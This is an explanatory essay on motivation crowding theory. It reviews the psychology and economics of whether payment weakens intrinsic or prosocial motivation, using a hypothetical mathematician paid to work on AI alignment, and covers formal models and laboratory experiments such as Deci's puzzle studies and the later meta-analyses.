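# Motivation crowding and whether payment undermines scientists' interest in their work

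## What it means for payment to displace interest

Motivation crowding theory is a body of work in psychology and economics on what happens when someone offers people money for an activity they already have their own reasons to do. Its central hypothesis is that the money can weaken those reasons, sometimes so much that people do less of the activity, or do it worse, than they would have for free. For example, a foundation might offer five million dollars to a mathematician who has worked for six years on a problem about prime numbers because she enjoys it. In return, she would spend the next three years on a problem in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A common worry is that the money will spoil something, but what it would spoil depends on why she works.

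Psychologists divide the mathematician's possible reasons into intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation is wanting to do it for a separate result, such as money, rank or praise. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, add that intrinsic motivation depends on both the person and the task, since people have it for some activities and not others. A mathematician who loves primes may therefore have no interest in alignment, in which case payment has none to displace. Ryan and Deci also reject the idea that extrinsic motivation is always grudging. A student who does homework for fear of her parents feels pushed, while one who does it because she thinks it valuable for her career does not, though both are working for a separate result.

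*Better to give and to compete* (2015) uses a definition of prosocial motivation from earlier work by Grant, "the desire to protect and promote the well-being of others through work". The mathematician might find alignment dull and still work hard at it because she thinks the world needs it done. Her prosocial motivation would then be strong and her intrinsic motivation weak, and a payment could affect either one without affecting the other.

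The price effect is the ordinary effect of pay, in which people do more of something when they are rewarded more for it. Crowding out is a fall in intrinsic or prosocial motivation caused by a reward or penalty. Crowding in is a rise in either kind of motivation caused by a reward, usually one that the recipient takes as recognition or support. (Economists also say that high interest rates crowd out private investment, but that use of the term doesn't involve a change in preferences.) *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), a survey of the evidence, treats the price effect and the crowding effect as operating at the same time, so that an employer sees only the net result.

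Suppose the mathematician works ten hours a week on a problem without pay. Paying her adds eight hours through the price effect and removes three by reducing her interest, so she now works fifteen. Crowding out has occurred even though her hours rose, and it becomes visible only when the pay stops and she works seven hours instead of the original ten. For pay to reduce her hours while it lasts, the loss of interest would have to outweigh the price effect, which is a much stronger claim than that some interest was lost.

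### Five claims that people run together

People who say that money undermines motivation may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

They may mean that interest falls after pay stops. Suppose the mathematician had already been playing with the alignment problem at weekends and was about to take it up full time. She accepts the money, does three years of excellent work, and then drops the problem for good, although without the contract she would have kept tinkering with it. The payment has reduced only her interest. It hasn't changed the quality of her work or her choice of problem, led anyone else to join or leave the field, or lowered her colleagues' opinion of her. Psychologists usually look for this effect with a free-choice measure, in which they leave a person alone with the task, unpaid and free to do something else, and record how long she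 spends on it. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), the original claim was only that interest falls in this way. The psychologist Edward Deci, who ran the founding experiments, did not dispute that a strong reward can drive behaviour while it lasts.

A research director is more likely to worry that the work will get worse while the pay lasts. Suppose the foundation pays only for finished theorems, and the mathematician, who has taken on a mortgage to match her pay, rushes out flawed proofs. When the contract ends, she returns to the same problem with as much pleasure as before and does it properly. The payment damaged three years of work without reducing her interest. A drop in quality alone is therefore weak evidence of crowding out, because she may have been anxious or hurried.

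Money can also change which problem a scientist chooses. If the mathematician leaves the primes for alignment, works as well as ever and enjoys both, the price effect fully explains the move, which the foundation intended, and no motive has suffered. The shift is harmful when the payer did not intend it. Frey and Jegen retell the case of a perfectionist girl in a violin class whose teachers introduced gold stars for time spent practising. She stopped trying new and difficult pieces and played easy ones she already knew, since those earned stars just as well. One anecdote proves little about violin classes and even less about mathematics, but it shows that a reward can change what someone practises without changing how long. The girl may have practised as much as before, and a record of her hours would have missed the change. A mathematician who earns a bonus for each published theorem has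 the same reason to pick theorems she is sure she can prove.

Payment can change who does a job without changing anyone's attitude to the work. Even if the mathematician turns the offer down and goes on exactly as before, the advertisement may have changed who applies. Some people who would otherwise have gone to a hedge fund now send in their papers, and perhaps some who would have come for a modest salary stay away. This is a selection effect, a change in who takes a job rather than in how a given person behaves in it. Frey and Jegen point to government employees, who in many countries accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere, possibly because public service attracts people who believe in it. They concede that better fringe benefits or lighter work would explain the gap equally well. If belief is the explanation, a large pay rise could alter the mix of recruits without altering the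 attitudes of people already in post. Whether the new mix would be better or worse depends on what the additional applicants can do.

Payment can also change what others think of a scientist's motives without changing the motives themselves. Suppose the mathematician takes the money, loves the work and does it well, but her colleagues wrongly conclude that she has sold out. Their opinion matters to her if she has what economists call image motivation, which is caring about what an act leads others, or oneself, to believe about one's motives. She might even refuse the five million for that reason alone, while remaining just as interested in the problem. Her colleagues' opinions could later discourage other people from applying, but that is a further claim, which needs evidence about applicants as well as about opinions.

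### What the payment depends on

A researcher can receive five million dollars in several forms, which differ in what triggers the payment and what she could lose if she fails to solve the problem.

| Form | What triggers payment | What failure on the problem costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Holding the post | Nothing at once; possibly the post later |
| Signing payment | Agreeing to join, sometimes with a duty to repay on leaving early | Nothing |
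| Bonus per result | Each theorem, paper or milestone | The bonus, every time |
| Prize | An outstanding result, after it exists | The chance of winning |
| Research grant | A plan that the funder approves; the money mostly buys staff, equipment and time | Nothing now; possibly the next grant |
| Fellowship paid whatever the outcome | Her record before the award | Nothing |

The rewards in the table differ in their contingency. A contingent reward depends on taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well. Much of the dispute over crowding out is about the effect of this condition. Ryan and Deci hold that virtually every kind of tangible reward undermines intrinsic motivation if people expect it and must perform the task to get it. Other researchers have pooled many of the same experiments and found that the damage is limited. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives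 Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, attribute the disagreement largely to decisions about which studies to include and which differences between them to count. They find less disagreement about verbal praise and unexpected rewards, neither of which reduces intrinsic motivation in these experiments.

A prize that a foundation announces in advance for the first proof of a conjecture resembles a bonus, because a mathematician can have it in mind while she works. If the same sum arrives unannounced ten years after the proof, it cannot have been her reason for working on it. A salary is harder to classify. She must turn up to receive it, but how far it feels contingent on results depends on what she believes about contract renewal.

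Parents seem to see a danger in paying children for each chore. In a survey that Frey and Jegen describe as small and unrepresentative, all the parents gave a lump sum of pocket money and expected some help around the house. The suspected danger is that a child who has been paid to mow the lawn will not mow it again for free, and may want money for washing the dishes too. This is weak evidence, and parents could have other reasons, such as not wanting to keep accounts.

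The size of a payment is separate from how much it depends on what the scientist produces. A five-million-dollar fellowship with no conditions is far larger than a payment of fifty dollars per lemma but barely depends on output, while the per-lemma payment depends on it entirely. An experiment in which small piece rates reduced interest in a puzzle is closer to the per-lemma payment, so a funder should be slow to apply its result to the fellowship.

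### Two literatures

The idea entered social science twice, about a year apart. In 1970 Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying for blood would erode the values that lead people to donate it. In 1971 Deci published a set of small experiments. Among other results, students who had been paid to solve puzzles later lost more of their interest in them than unpaid students did. The economists Robert Solow (1971) and Kenneth Arrow (1972) reviewed Titmuss's book and saw no reason why a higher price should bring in less blood. Tibor Scitovsky drew on psychological research on curiosity and stimulation in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). The Swiss economist Bruno Frey took up the conflict between pay and intrinsic motivation in articles in 1990 and 1992 and in *Not Just for the Money* (1997), which *Intrinsic vs extrinsic motivation* (2024) describes as the first book-length treatment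 of intrinsic motivation in economics.

Frey and Jegen noticed that the followers of Titmuss and the followers of Deci hardly ever cited each other. One reason is that they were arguing with different opponents. Deci's followers were arguing with the behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. Behaviourists held that a reward makes an act more frequent, and that the frequency gradually returns to its starting level once the reward stops. Ryan and colleagues recount that primate studies around 1950 had already produced results that didn't fit this account, because introducing a reward could disrupt activities the animals had been doing out of curiosity. Psychologists could therefore test the account by seeing whether behaviour fell below its starting level after the reward stopped. This required a task people liked, such as a puzzle, and a period of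 observation after the last payment.

Economists expect payment to increase a behaviour (the price effect), so they were struck by the finding that a payment could reduce it while still on offer. Romaniuc (2016), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Economics*, recounts that Frey first heard of the psychologists' findings at meetings in Austria in the early 1980s and then raised them with colleagues while visiting the University of Chicago. George Stigler, who had invited him, thought the idea ridiculous, and some assistant professors advised Frey to read a textbook. Only Gary Becker was encouraging. The story rests on Frey's own recollection in 2014, but it fits the description of economists in Foss (2012), *More on Performance Pay and Motivation Crowding Out*, as generally fascinated by psychology but also dismissive of it, often ill-temperedly.

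Becker, who supported Frey, had already included concern for others in the utility function, the formula economists use to represent a person's preferences. Frey did the same with intrinsic motivation, adding satisfaction from the act as a term alongside money. He told Romaniuc that he had "no interest in defining it" further. This made the concept easy to apply to honest taxpaying, care for the environment and blood donation, which people don't generally do for fun. It also left the concept open to an objection that the economist David Kreps raised in 1997, that the theory can explain any behaviour if following a norm can enter the utility function directly. This is a good objection to the theory as an explanation, but it has less force against an experiment that finds people doing less for pay than for nothing, because that result holds whatever the motive is called.

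According to Promberger and Marteau, psychologists and economists use the same words for different things. Psychologists count a motive as intrinsic only if a person does the task exclusively for its own sake, and they look for damage after the reward has ended. Economists include altruism, civic-mindedness and anything else that runs against narrow self-interest, and they mostly look for damage while the incentive is in place. If the mathematician works harder under contract and then drops the subject, a psychologist would report that payment undermined her motivation, while an economist might report that it did not. Festré and Garrouste (2015), in *Theory and Evidence in Psychology and Economics About Motivation Crowding Out*, think the two traditions are hard to reconcile for similar reasons, but that experimental economics might bring them together.

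The two effects also appear in different settings. Promberger and Marteau find the psychologists' effect mainly in simple tasks that people were already doing a great deal. The participants were children in about half of those studies and college students in the rest. They find the economists' effect mainly where one party, such as an employer or a charity that relies on volunteers, gains from another's effort. Both descriptions partly fit a mathematician under contract to a foundation, since she likes the work and someone else wants the results. But she was drawing a salary and collecting citations long before the offer came, so even her work on the primes would fail the psychologists' strict test, which requires that the activity be its own only reward.

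## Why payment might reduce motivation: the proposed mechanisms

Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms by which money might weaken a person's own reasons for working. Payment may make her feel controlled, change what she believes about her own motives, signal something discouraging about the job, or change what other people believe about her. All four mechanisms predict some harm from a small payment per puzzle solved, but their predictions can conflict for a payment of five million dollars with no deadlines.

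### Feeling controlled

Deci and Ryan's explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, starts from two psychological needs, competence and autonomy. Ryan and colleagues define competence as feeling effective and having chances to use and develop one's abilities. Autonomy is seeing oneself as the source of one's own behaviour, or acting on one's own values. A reward can help or hinder either need. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, quotes a passage in which Deci wrote that every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational one. The mathematician's interest falls if she feels the foundation's money as pressure, because she comes to see the foundation as the cause of her work, but it rises if she takes the money as evidence that she is good at the work.

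The theory predicts different effects for different kinds of reward. Payment for doing or finishing a task controls people and gives them little information about how well they did, so it should lower their interest. Payment for reaching a standard also controls people, but those who receive it learn that they are competent, which should offset part of the loss of interest. Praise should raise interest unless the speaker uses it to apply pressure, for example by telling someone that she did well, as she should. An unexpected reward should not affect interest, because it arrives too late to have controlled the work. Rewards that depend on something other than the task, such as employment benefits, should also have no effect. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation More Smoke Than Fire* (2013) explains that this is because they convey no information.

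Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* and found that people spent less free time on a task after all three kinds of contingent payment. The drop was smallest when payment depended on reaching a standard, as the theory predicts, though other researchers dispute their interpretation of the experiments.

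The theory is hard to refute if the only evidence that a reward was controlling is that it reduced interest. Psychologists can avoid this circularity by measuring perceived control and competence separately from interest, but the results have been mixed. Phillips and Lord (1980), for instance, found that rewards changed how competent people felt without changing their interest. The theory may therefore correctly predict which rewards reduce interest but give the wrong explanation.

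An established mathematician probably learns little about her ability from a bonus for work in number theory, since she already knows from referees and rivals how good she is at it. She would learn more from a reward for her first paper on alignment, a subject in which she has no track record.

### Inferring one's own motives

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett proposed another explanation in 1973, the overjustification hypothesis. It rests on the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which says that people partly work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances they do it in. They rely on this most when their feelings are weak or unclear. A person who does puzzles for nothing will probably conclude that she likes them. If someone pays her, the money is enough to explain why she does them, and she may conclude that she likes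 them less than she had thought. This can happen even if she doesn't feel any pressure.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had found the opposite effect with a boring task in 1959. They paid participants to tell another student that the task was enjoyable, and those who got 1 dollar later rated it more enjoyable than those who got 20. On Bem's reading, the participants who got 1 dollar saw it as too little to explain what they had said, so they concluded they must have meant it.

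Self-perception theory implies that interest and pay interact rather than simply add up. Calder (1975), in *The Self-Perception of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, tested this on 40 male undergraduates by varying both the pay and the intrinsic motivation for a set of puzzles. The two interacted in their effect on how satisfying the students found the task, but the students' later behavior showed only a trend in the same direction. This small experiment therefore gives the theory modest support.

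Bénabou and Tirole offer a version of the idea that assumes only that people remember imperfectly. Someone halfway through proving a theorem may wonder why she is bothering. She cannot recall exactly how satisfying her earlier proofs were, but she remembers that she took on the work for little money, so she infers that they must have been quite satisfying and carries on. A mathematician paid five million dollars could not reassure herself this way, because the money would explain why she had started.

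If people do infer their motives in this way, payment should harm a new interest more than an old one. The mathematician can infer that she likes prime numbers from the six years of evenings and weekends she has spent on them. If she takes up alignment in the week the money arrives, she has no such evidence that she likes it, and her feelings about it may still be weak.

Some evidence counts against the inference itself. In 1972 Kruglanski, Alon and Lewis found that rewards lowered fifth graders' interest in games. When they asked the children a week later why they had played, only 2 of the 36 who had received rewards mentioned the reward. Children may draw conclusions they can't report, but if they had decided they were playing for the reward, one would expect more of them to mention it.

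It is also easy to mistake a simpler reaction for overjustification. Frey and Jegen retell an old Jewish fable in which a gang of bigots came every day to jeer at a tailor. He paid them a dime each for jeering, then a nickel, then a penny, at which point they said they would not jeer for so little and left. They may have come to believe they were jeering for the money, which would be overjustification. But they may equally have resented the pay cut, which people can do without changing their minds about why they do the work.

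### The price effect against the crowding effect

In Frey's more general account, any outside intervention, including fines and rules as well as payments, can raise or lower intrinsic motivation. Frey and Jegen describe two ways an intervention can lower it. People may feel that they no longer decide for themselves, as in cognitive evaluation theory. They may also feel that the payer has failed to acknowledge the motivation they already had, which damages their self-esteem.

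An intervention that people find supportive should increase their intrinsic motivation. Frey and Jegen's example is a patient who kept failing to take her blood-pressure medicine, despite her doctor's warnings and several trips to the emergency room. She began taking it when a new doctor asked her what time of day would suit her best. This is a single anecdote and involves no payment, but it illustrates what they mean by support.

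In Frey's model a person chooses a level of performance, P. The benefits to her are B and the costs are C, and both depend on P and on the size of the outside intervention, E. She chooses P to make B(P,E) − C(P,E) as large as possible. Extra performance brings her less and less additional benefit and costs her more and more, so she stops where the next unit would cost as much as it is worth:

B_P = C_P

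Here B_P is the additional benefit from a little more performance and C_P is the additional cost. Now suppose the foundation raises E slightly. Both sides of the equation change, partly because E has changed and partly because she adjusts P in response:

B_PE + B_PP · dP/dE = C_PE + C_PP · dP/dE

The term B_PE is the change in the additional benefit when E rises, and C_PE is the corresponding change in the additional cost. B_PP and C_PP are the changes in the same two quantities when P rises. Collecting the terms in dP/dE gives

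dP/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive, because C_PP is positive and B_PP is negative, so whether she does more or less depends on the numerator. The price effect, −C_PE, is positive when the intervention lowers the cost of performing or raises the cost of slacking. The crowding effect, B_PE, is negative for crowding out and positive for crowding in. Standard economic theory sets it to zero. Performance falls only if B_PE is negative and larger in size than C_PE.

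The derivation shows what must be true for pay to reduce work, but not why B_PE should be negative, which Frey takes from psychology. Bénabou and Tirole object to this, and in their own models they try to derive the crowding effect from what people know and believe. The formula also describes only a small change in E. Predicting the effect of going from nothing to five million dollars would require knowing how both terms change along the way.

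An invented example shows why the size of the payment matters. Suppose a person's effort equals her interest plus her pay, both measured in the same units. Her interest is 10 when she works unpaid and drops to 6 once anyone offers her any pay.

| Pay | Own interest | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Withdrawn, and interest does not recover | 6 | 6 |

A payment of 2 reduces effort, a payment of 4 leaves it unchanged, and a payment of 6 raises it, even though the person loses the same amount of interest at 2 as at 6. An experimenter who tested only 2 or only 6 would draw the wrong general conclusion. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern, in which a small payment per correct answer lowered scores on an IQ test and a large enough one did not.

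The drop from 10 to 6 is an assumption, but a larger drop would not change the conclusion about very large payments. Unless she comes to dislike the work, her interest can fall by at most 10, so any pay above 10 produces more effort than no pay. This assumes that each extra unit of pay keeps producing an extra unit of effort. A mathematician who already works every waking hour cannot work more, so the money can change only what she works on. The last row of the table applies only after the pay ends, as it does with a three-year contract. It may never apply to someone with an income for life.

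### What the offer tells the worker about the job

In the 2003 paper, Bénabou and Tirole explain crowding out without assuming that people dislike being paid. An employer often knows something about a task that the worker doesn't, such as how tedious it is, so the worker treats the offer of payment as a clue about the task. Their example is Tom Sawyer, who makes other boys pay to whitewash a fence he was supposed to whitewash himself, which leads them to conclude that the work must be fun.

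Let V be what success is worth to the worker in itself, b the bonus she gets for success, θ (theta) her chance of succeeding, and c the burden of doing the work. If she knew c, she would work whenever θ(V + b) was at least as large as c, and a higher bonus could only encourage her. In the model, the employer knows c, but the worker has only a hint of it, from friends or from her first days on the job. She works if θ(V + b) is at least as large as her estimate of c. An employer who knows that the work is dull expects her to have picked up discouraging hints and worries that she won't bother, so the employer offers a higher bonus. The worker understands this, so a high bonus raises her estimate of c.

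Workers who receive larger bonuses therefore think less of the task, both now and later. But among the bonuses that employers choose to offer, a larger one always makes the worker more likely to do the work, because otherwise the employer would save money by paying the smaller one. So the model explains why interest falls after pay ends better than it explains why people would do less while they are being paid.

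Bénabou and Tirole also warn that data from real workplaces can make bonuses appear to backfire when they don't. Employers offer the largest bonuses for the jobs that people least want to do, so a comparison across jobs may show less effort where bonuses are higher, even though each bonus increased the effort of the person who got it.

The offer of a bonus is discouraging only under two conditions. The payer must know something that the recipient does not, which is more likely with a child starting a new school subject than with an adult in a standard job. The payer must also be more inclined to offer the bonus when that information is unfavorable. Bénabou and Tirole describe a manager who moves from a fixed salary to running a new division, with pay that depends on its results. The bonus comes with a show of trust, so it should raise his confidence. An unpromised reward given afterward can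 also raise confidence, since the payer had no obligation to give it and the recipient learns that her work impressed someone.

The foundation in the mathematician's case may know from years of making grants that alignment work is frustrating and that progress is hard to recognise. But the mathematician can read published papers and call people who work in the field. The more she can find out for herself, the less she needs to infer from the size of the offer.

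An up-front payment can be a more encouraging signal if the employer knows more than the worker about her ability. In another invented example, with money in units of $100,000, success is worth 10 to the worker and 20 to the employer, and trying costs the worker 6. An able worker succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 40%. The employer knows which type she is, but she doesn't. A weak worker who knew her odds would need a bonus of 5 for success to make trying worthwhile, which would leave the employer an expected profit of 6. If the employer instead pays 2 up front and no bonus, the expected profit is still 6 from a weak worker but 14 from an able one. The employer gains nothing by offering a weak worker the up-front payment instead of the bonus, so a worker who receives that offer can reasonably believe that she is able.

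The same payment would not show that the task is pleasant, because the employer profits equally from a completed job whether or not the worker enjoyed it. Bénabou and Tirole add that large upfront payments tend to attract people the employer does not want, such as lazy workers it cannot tell apart from diligent ones.

### What payment does to a reputation

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, a paper of 2006, turn to what other people learn from seeing someone work for pay. The person in this model knows her own motives, but her colleagues must guess at them from what she does and what she gets for it. She chooses how much to do, a, in order to maximise

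(v_a + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + μ_a · E(v_a given a, y) − μ_y · E(v_y given a, y)

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| v_a · a | The value she puts on the act itself, times how much of it she does |
| v_y · y · a | The reward per unit, y, times the amount done, weighted by how much she cares about money, v_y |
| − C(a) | The cost to her in time and effort |
| + μ_a · E(v_a given a, y) | What she gains from others' best estimate of her public spirit, once they have seen the act and the reward |
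| − μ_y · E(v_y given a, y) | What she loses from their best estimate of her greed |

The weights μ_a and μ_y combine how visible the act is with how much she cares about each part of her reputation. If nobody can see what she does, both weights are zero and only the first three terms remain, so an experimenter can test the model by paying some people in public and others in private. Bénabou and Tirole allow an exception when a person may later forget why she did something and judge her motives by her past actions. A secret payment can then still damage her self-image.

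When there is no reward, a scientist's colleagues can attribute her effort to public spirit, after allowing for her wish to look good. With a reward of y per unit of effort, they learn only the sum v_a + y · v_y, where v_a is her public spirit and v_y is her love of money, and they cannot tell how much of the sum comes from each. In the simplest version of the model, where the two traits vary independently across people, colleagues attribute a fraction 1/(1 + y²s²) of any extra effort to public spirit. Here s is the ratio of the spread in people's love of money to the spread in their public spirit. If s is 1, the fraction is a half at a reward of 1 and a tenth at a reward of 3.

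The loss of reputation can outweigh the price effect over a wide range of rewards. Bénabou and Tirole plot a case in which people care about looking public-spirited but don't mind looking greedy. For the strongest concern for reputation they plot, their formula gives an average contribution of 48 with no reward and about 40 with a reward of 7. The average passes 48 again only when the reward is nearly 13. They conclude that crowding out can make "all but very large rewards inferior to none". Very large rewards raise contributions above the no-reward level because a person can lose only the credit she was getting for public spirit, while in the model the value of the money grows without limit.

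In this model, payment also attracts people who care more about money and can drive away some who care more about the cause. Colleagues who know about this selection effect will think less of the average participant.

Observers are especially quick to infer greed at the point where a person starts to make money from an act rather than lose it. In a laboratory, that point is a payment close to zero, since participants have nothing better to do with the hour. Elsewhere, it is the amount the person could have earned doing something else. If a hedge fund would pay a mathematician three million dollars over three years, she still makes a sacrifice by working on alignment for one million over the same period. By this argument, an offer slightly above three million would do the most to make her look greedy. The effect is strongest when observers know little about how much she cares about money but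 a lot about how much she cares about the work, which may well be true of mathematicians judging one another.

A scientist might try to protect her reputation by taking a job but refusing some of the pay. Bénabou and Tirole show that this can fail, because her colleagues may take the refusal as a sign that she cares a great deal about appearances. If so, she is better off accepting the full amount, as everyone else does.

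A second invented example applies the argument to large sums. Suppose that only people who sincerely care about alignment join when the work is unpaid, so colleagues assume that everyone who joins is sincere. Once the foundation pays, 40% of those who join come for the money, and colleagues cannot tell which ones, so they put the chance that the mathematician is sincere at 60%. If being thought sincere is worth $500,000 to her, she loses 40% of that, or $200,000. Compared with joining unpaid, she is $100,000 worse off if she is offered $100,000 and $4.8 million better off if she is offered $5 million.

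This result depends on the image loss having a limit. A larger offer would probably attract more people who come for the money, but even if everyone came for the money, she would lose only the $500,000. The limit disappears if colleagues begin to dislike her for taking the money, or refuse to work with her, and do so more strongly the more she takes. The loss could then grow as fast as the offer.

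The example also assumes that the five-millionth dollar is worth as much to her as the first, which may be false if she is already well off. If each extra dollar were worth less than 4 cents to her, measured against what a dollar was worth when she put a price on her reputation, $5 million would not make up for the loss. In Bénabou and Tirole's own model, the value of money is constant, but they describe parts of the model as local approximations, which is a reason not to rely on it for sums that would change someone's life.

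Finally, the example treats her as an average member of the group. Colleagues who have known her for twenty years already have a view of her motives, and they may not change it much when newcomers arrive who work mainly for money.

### A large offer with no conditions

Now suppose that the foundation gives the mathematician five million dollars that she can keep whatever she does afterwards. This payment has no price effect on her effort (Frey's C_PE is zero), because she gives up exactly as much as before to work an extra hour. If her effort changes, it must be because her interest has changed or because she is richer. Bénabou and Tirole note that a large lump sum makes further income worth less to a cautious person, which can make her harder to motivate with money later.

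Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that such a gift will not reduce her interest as long as she doesn't feel pressured by it. She might feel pressured even without a contract, for instance if the foundation announces the sum in the newspapers and calls every month to ask about her progress. Overjustification depends instead on whether the money explains why she is doing the work. If she would have received the same money for continuing to work on prime numbers, it does not explain a move to alignment, so her interest should survive.

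The two theories have different implications for a payment that she gets only for joining, with no targets or supervision. Cognitive evaluation theory gives no reason to expect harm if she feels perfectly free. Overjustification theory does give a reason, because the money is an obvious explanation for her move, and a larger sum makes that explanation more convincing.

In Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, the effect of payment on a scientist's motivation depends on what she thinks the foundation paying her knows. If the foundation chose her after studying her record, a large upfront payment may make her more confident that she can do the work, whereas cognitive evaluation theory would predict no change. If the foundation pays only people who do the work, and can check that they do, the payment acts like a bonus in the model, and a large bonus suggests that the work is unpleasant.

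Psychologists have typically found that unconditional rewards have no effect on interest, but Bénabou and Tirole point out that these experiments do not test their claim. Experimenters give such rewards at random and have no stake in the result, so a participant has no reason to take the money as a judgement of her ability.

Removing the targets does little to protect her reputation. Her colleagues see that she changed fields and received five million dollars, and they may conclude that she did it for the money whether or not the contract included targets for theorems. If they know that she could have kept the money without changing fields, they have much less reason to doubt her motives.

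Whether a larger offer is safer also depends on the mechanism. In the reputation model, a large enough sum overcomes the scientist's reluctance to accept, as long as the image loss has a limit and she still values the money. But if she judges her motives by what she was paid, a larger sum damages her interest more. Both effects could occur in the same person. She might accept the five million despite what her colleagues think, then find when the contract ends that she no longer thinks about the problem at weekends.

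## Laboratory experiments on interest after payment ends

An experimenter can find out in a few hours whether people lose interest in a puzzle once she stops paying them to solve it. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments of roughly this kind since 1971, mostly on students and young children. They still disagree about how often people lose interest and why.

### Deci's puzzles

Deci described two laboratory experiments and one field experiment in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 undergraduates arranged the blocks of a Soma puzzle to match pictures of shapes. Each student came for three sessions, at least a day apart. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, on the pretext of choosing more materials, and told the student to do whatever they liked. The room had magazines as well as puzzles.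 A hidden observer recorded how many seconds the student spent on the puzzles, and Deci used this time as the free-choice measure.

Nobody received money in the first session. In the second, Deci offered half of the students one dollar (about eight dollars today) for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them that the budget had covered only one paid session. The other half worked unpaid throughout and knew nothing about the money.

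| Average seconds spent on puzzles during the break | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248.2 | 313.9 | 198.5 |
| Never paid | 213.9 | 205.7 | 241.8 |

The paid students spent more of their break on the puzzles while money was on offer. After payment ended, they spent 50 seconds less than at the start, whereas the unpaid students spent 28 seconds more. The difference between these changes is the 77.6 seconds that Lavorata quotes in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, about a sixth of the break.

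Lavorata calls the drop significant, but Ryan and colleagues call it only marginally significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce such a gap 5% to 10% of the time. They also write that the unpaid students lost a little interest, but according to the averages above, those students became more interested, which accounts for more than a third of the gap. The paid group had also started 34 seconds ahead, and a group that starts high by luck tends to drop back later even without payment.

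In Deci's field experiment, two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper on different shifts. After four ordinary weeks, Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then told its members the funds had run out. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team improved little after the money stopped and tended to miss more shifts. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, though practice can also make people faster. With only two teams, almost any other difference between them could explain the result.

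In the remaining experiment, he used the puzzles again with another 24 students, but offered praise instead of money. He told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well, and told those who failed that it was hard and they had been making good progress. The praised students continued to spend as much time on the puzzles, while the other students spent less.

Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, soon raised several problems with Deci's methods. Even Ryan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, concede that the results may be unreliable because the groups were small and had different starting points. The three experiments make a stronger case for investigating whether payment undermines interest than for concluding that it does.

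### A promised certificate

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett ran a stronger test in 1973 with 51 nursery-school children. They first put out felt-tip pens and drawing paper in the classroom and watched who chose to draw. They kept only the most interested half or so of the children, as Promberger and Marteau point out.

An experimenter then took each child to another room to draw for a few minutes. She showed the children in the expected-award group a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, and promised them one for drawing. The children in the unexpected-award group got the same certificate as a surprise after they drew. Those in the no-award group got nothing.

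One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, and observers recorded how the children spent their free play. The expected-award group drew for 8.6% of that time, compared with 18.1% for the unexpected-award group and 16.7% for the no-award group.

Two of the groups received the same certificate, so receiving one can't explain the difference. The promise seems to have caused the difference. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation after a week or more, and the children had no regular payment to resent losing. But they drew for the certificate only once, and it was not money, so the result is weak evidence of what happens to an adult who has earned a salary for the same work for twenty years.

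### How two reviews reached opposite conclusions

By the early 1990s, researchers had run enough experiments to combine in a meta-analysis, which puts the results on a common scale and averages them. The scale here is *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.34 means the average rewarded person spent less time on the task than about 63% of unrewarded people.

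Cameron and Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that reward does not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation. The one exception they found was that people spent slightly less of their free-choice time on a task after they had expected a tangible reward simply for doing it. Eisenberger and Cameron argued in 1996 that rewards do harm only under restricted conditions that are easy to avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a review of 128 experiments. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect.

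The 1999 review gives these averages:

| Reward | Free-choice time (*d*) | Self-reported interest (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| All tangible rewards | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Expected, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Expected, for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Expected, for doing well | −0.28 | No reliable change |
| Unexpected | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Tangible rewards changed what people did in their free time much more than what they said about the task. If payment had made the task less enjoyable, their questionnaire answers would probably have shown it more clearly. The questionnaires may be too coarse, since a person who circles 6 out of 7 with or without a reward could still have lost a little interest. But people may also leave a task alone for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. A student who has just earned money from puzzles may think of them as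 the work part of the session and the magazines as the break.

Tangible rewards for taking part also lowered free-choice time more among children (by 0.43) than among college students (by 0.21). Praise raised it by 0.43 among the students but by only 0.11 among the children, and the effect on the children was not reliable. Established scientists are older than either group, so an average drawn largely from schoolchildren probably overstates how much tangible rewards reduce scientists' interest.

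The disagreement arose partly because Cameron and Pierce averaged the results for dull and interesting tasks together. Rewards do not reduce people's interest in dull tasks and sometimes raise it, so including these tasks brings the average effect closer to zero. Deci and colleagues objected that the hypothesis had only ever been about interesting tasks, and Promberger and Marteau note that some researchers outside the dispute agree.

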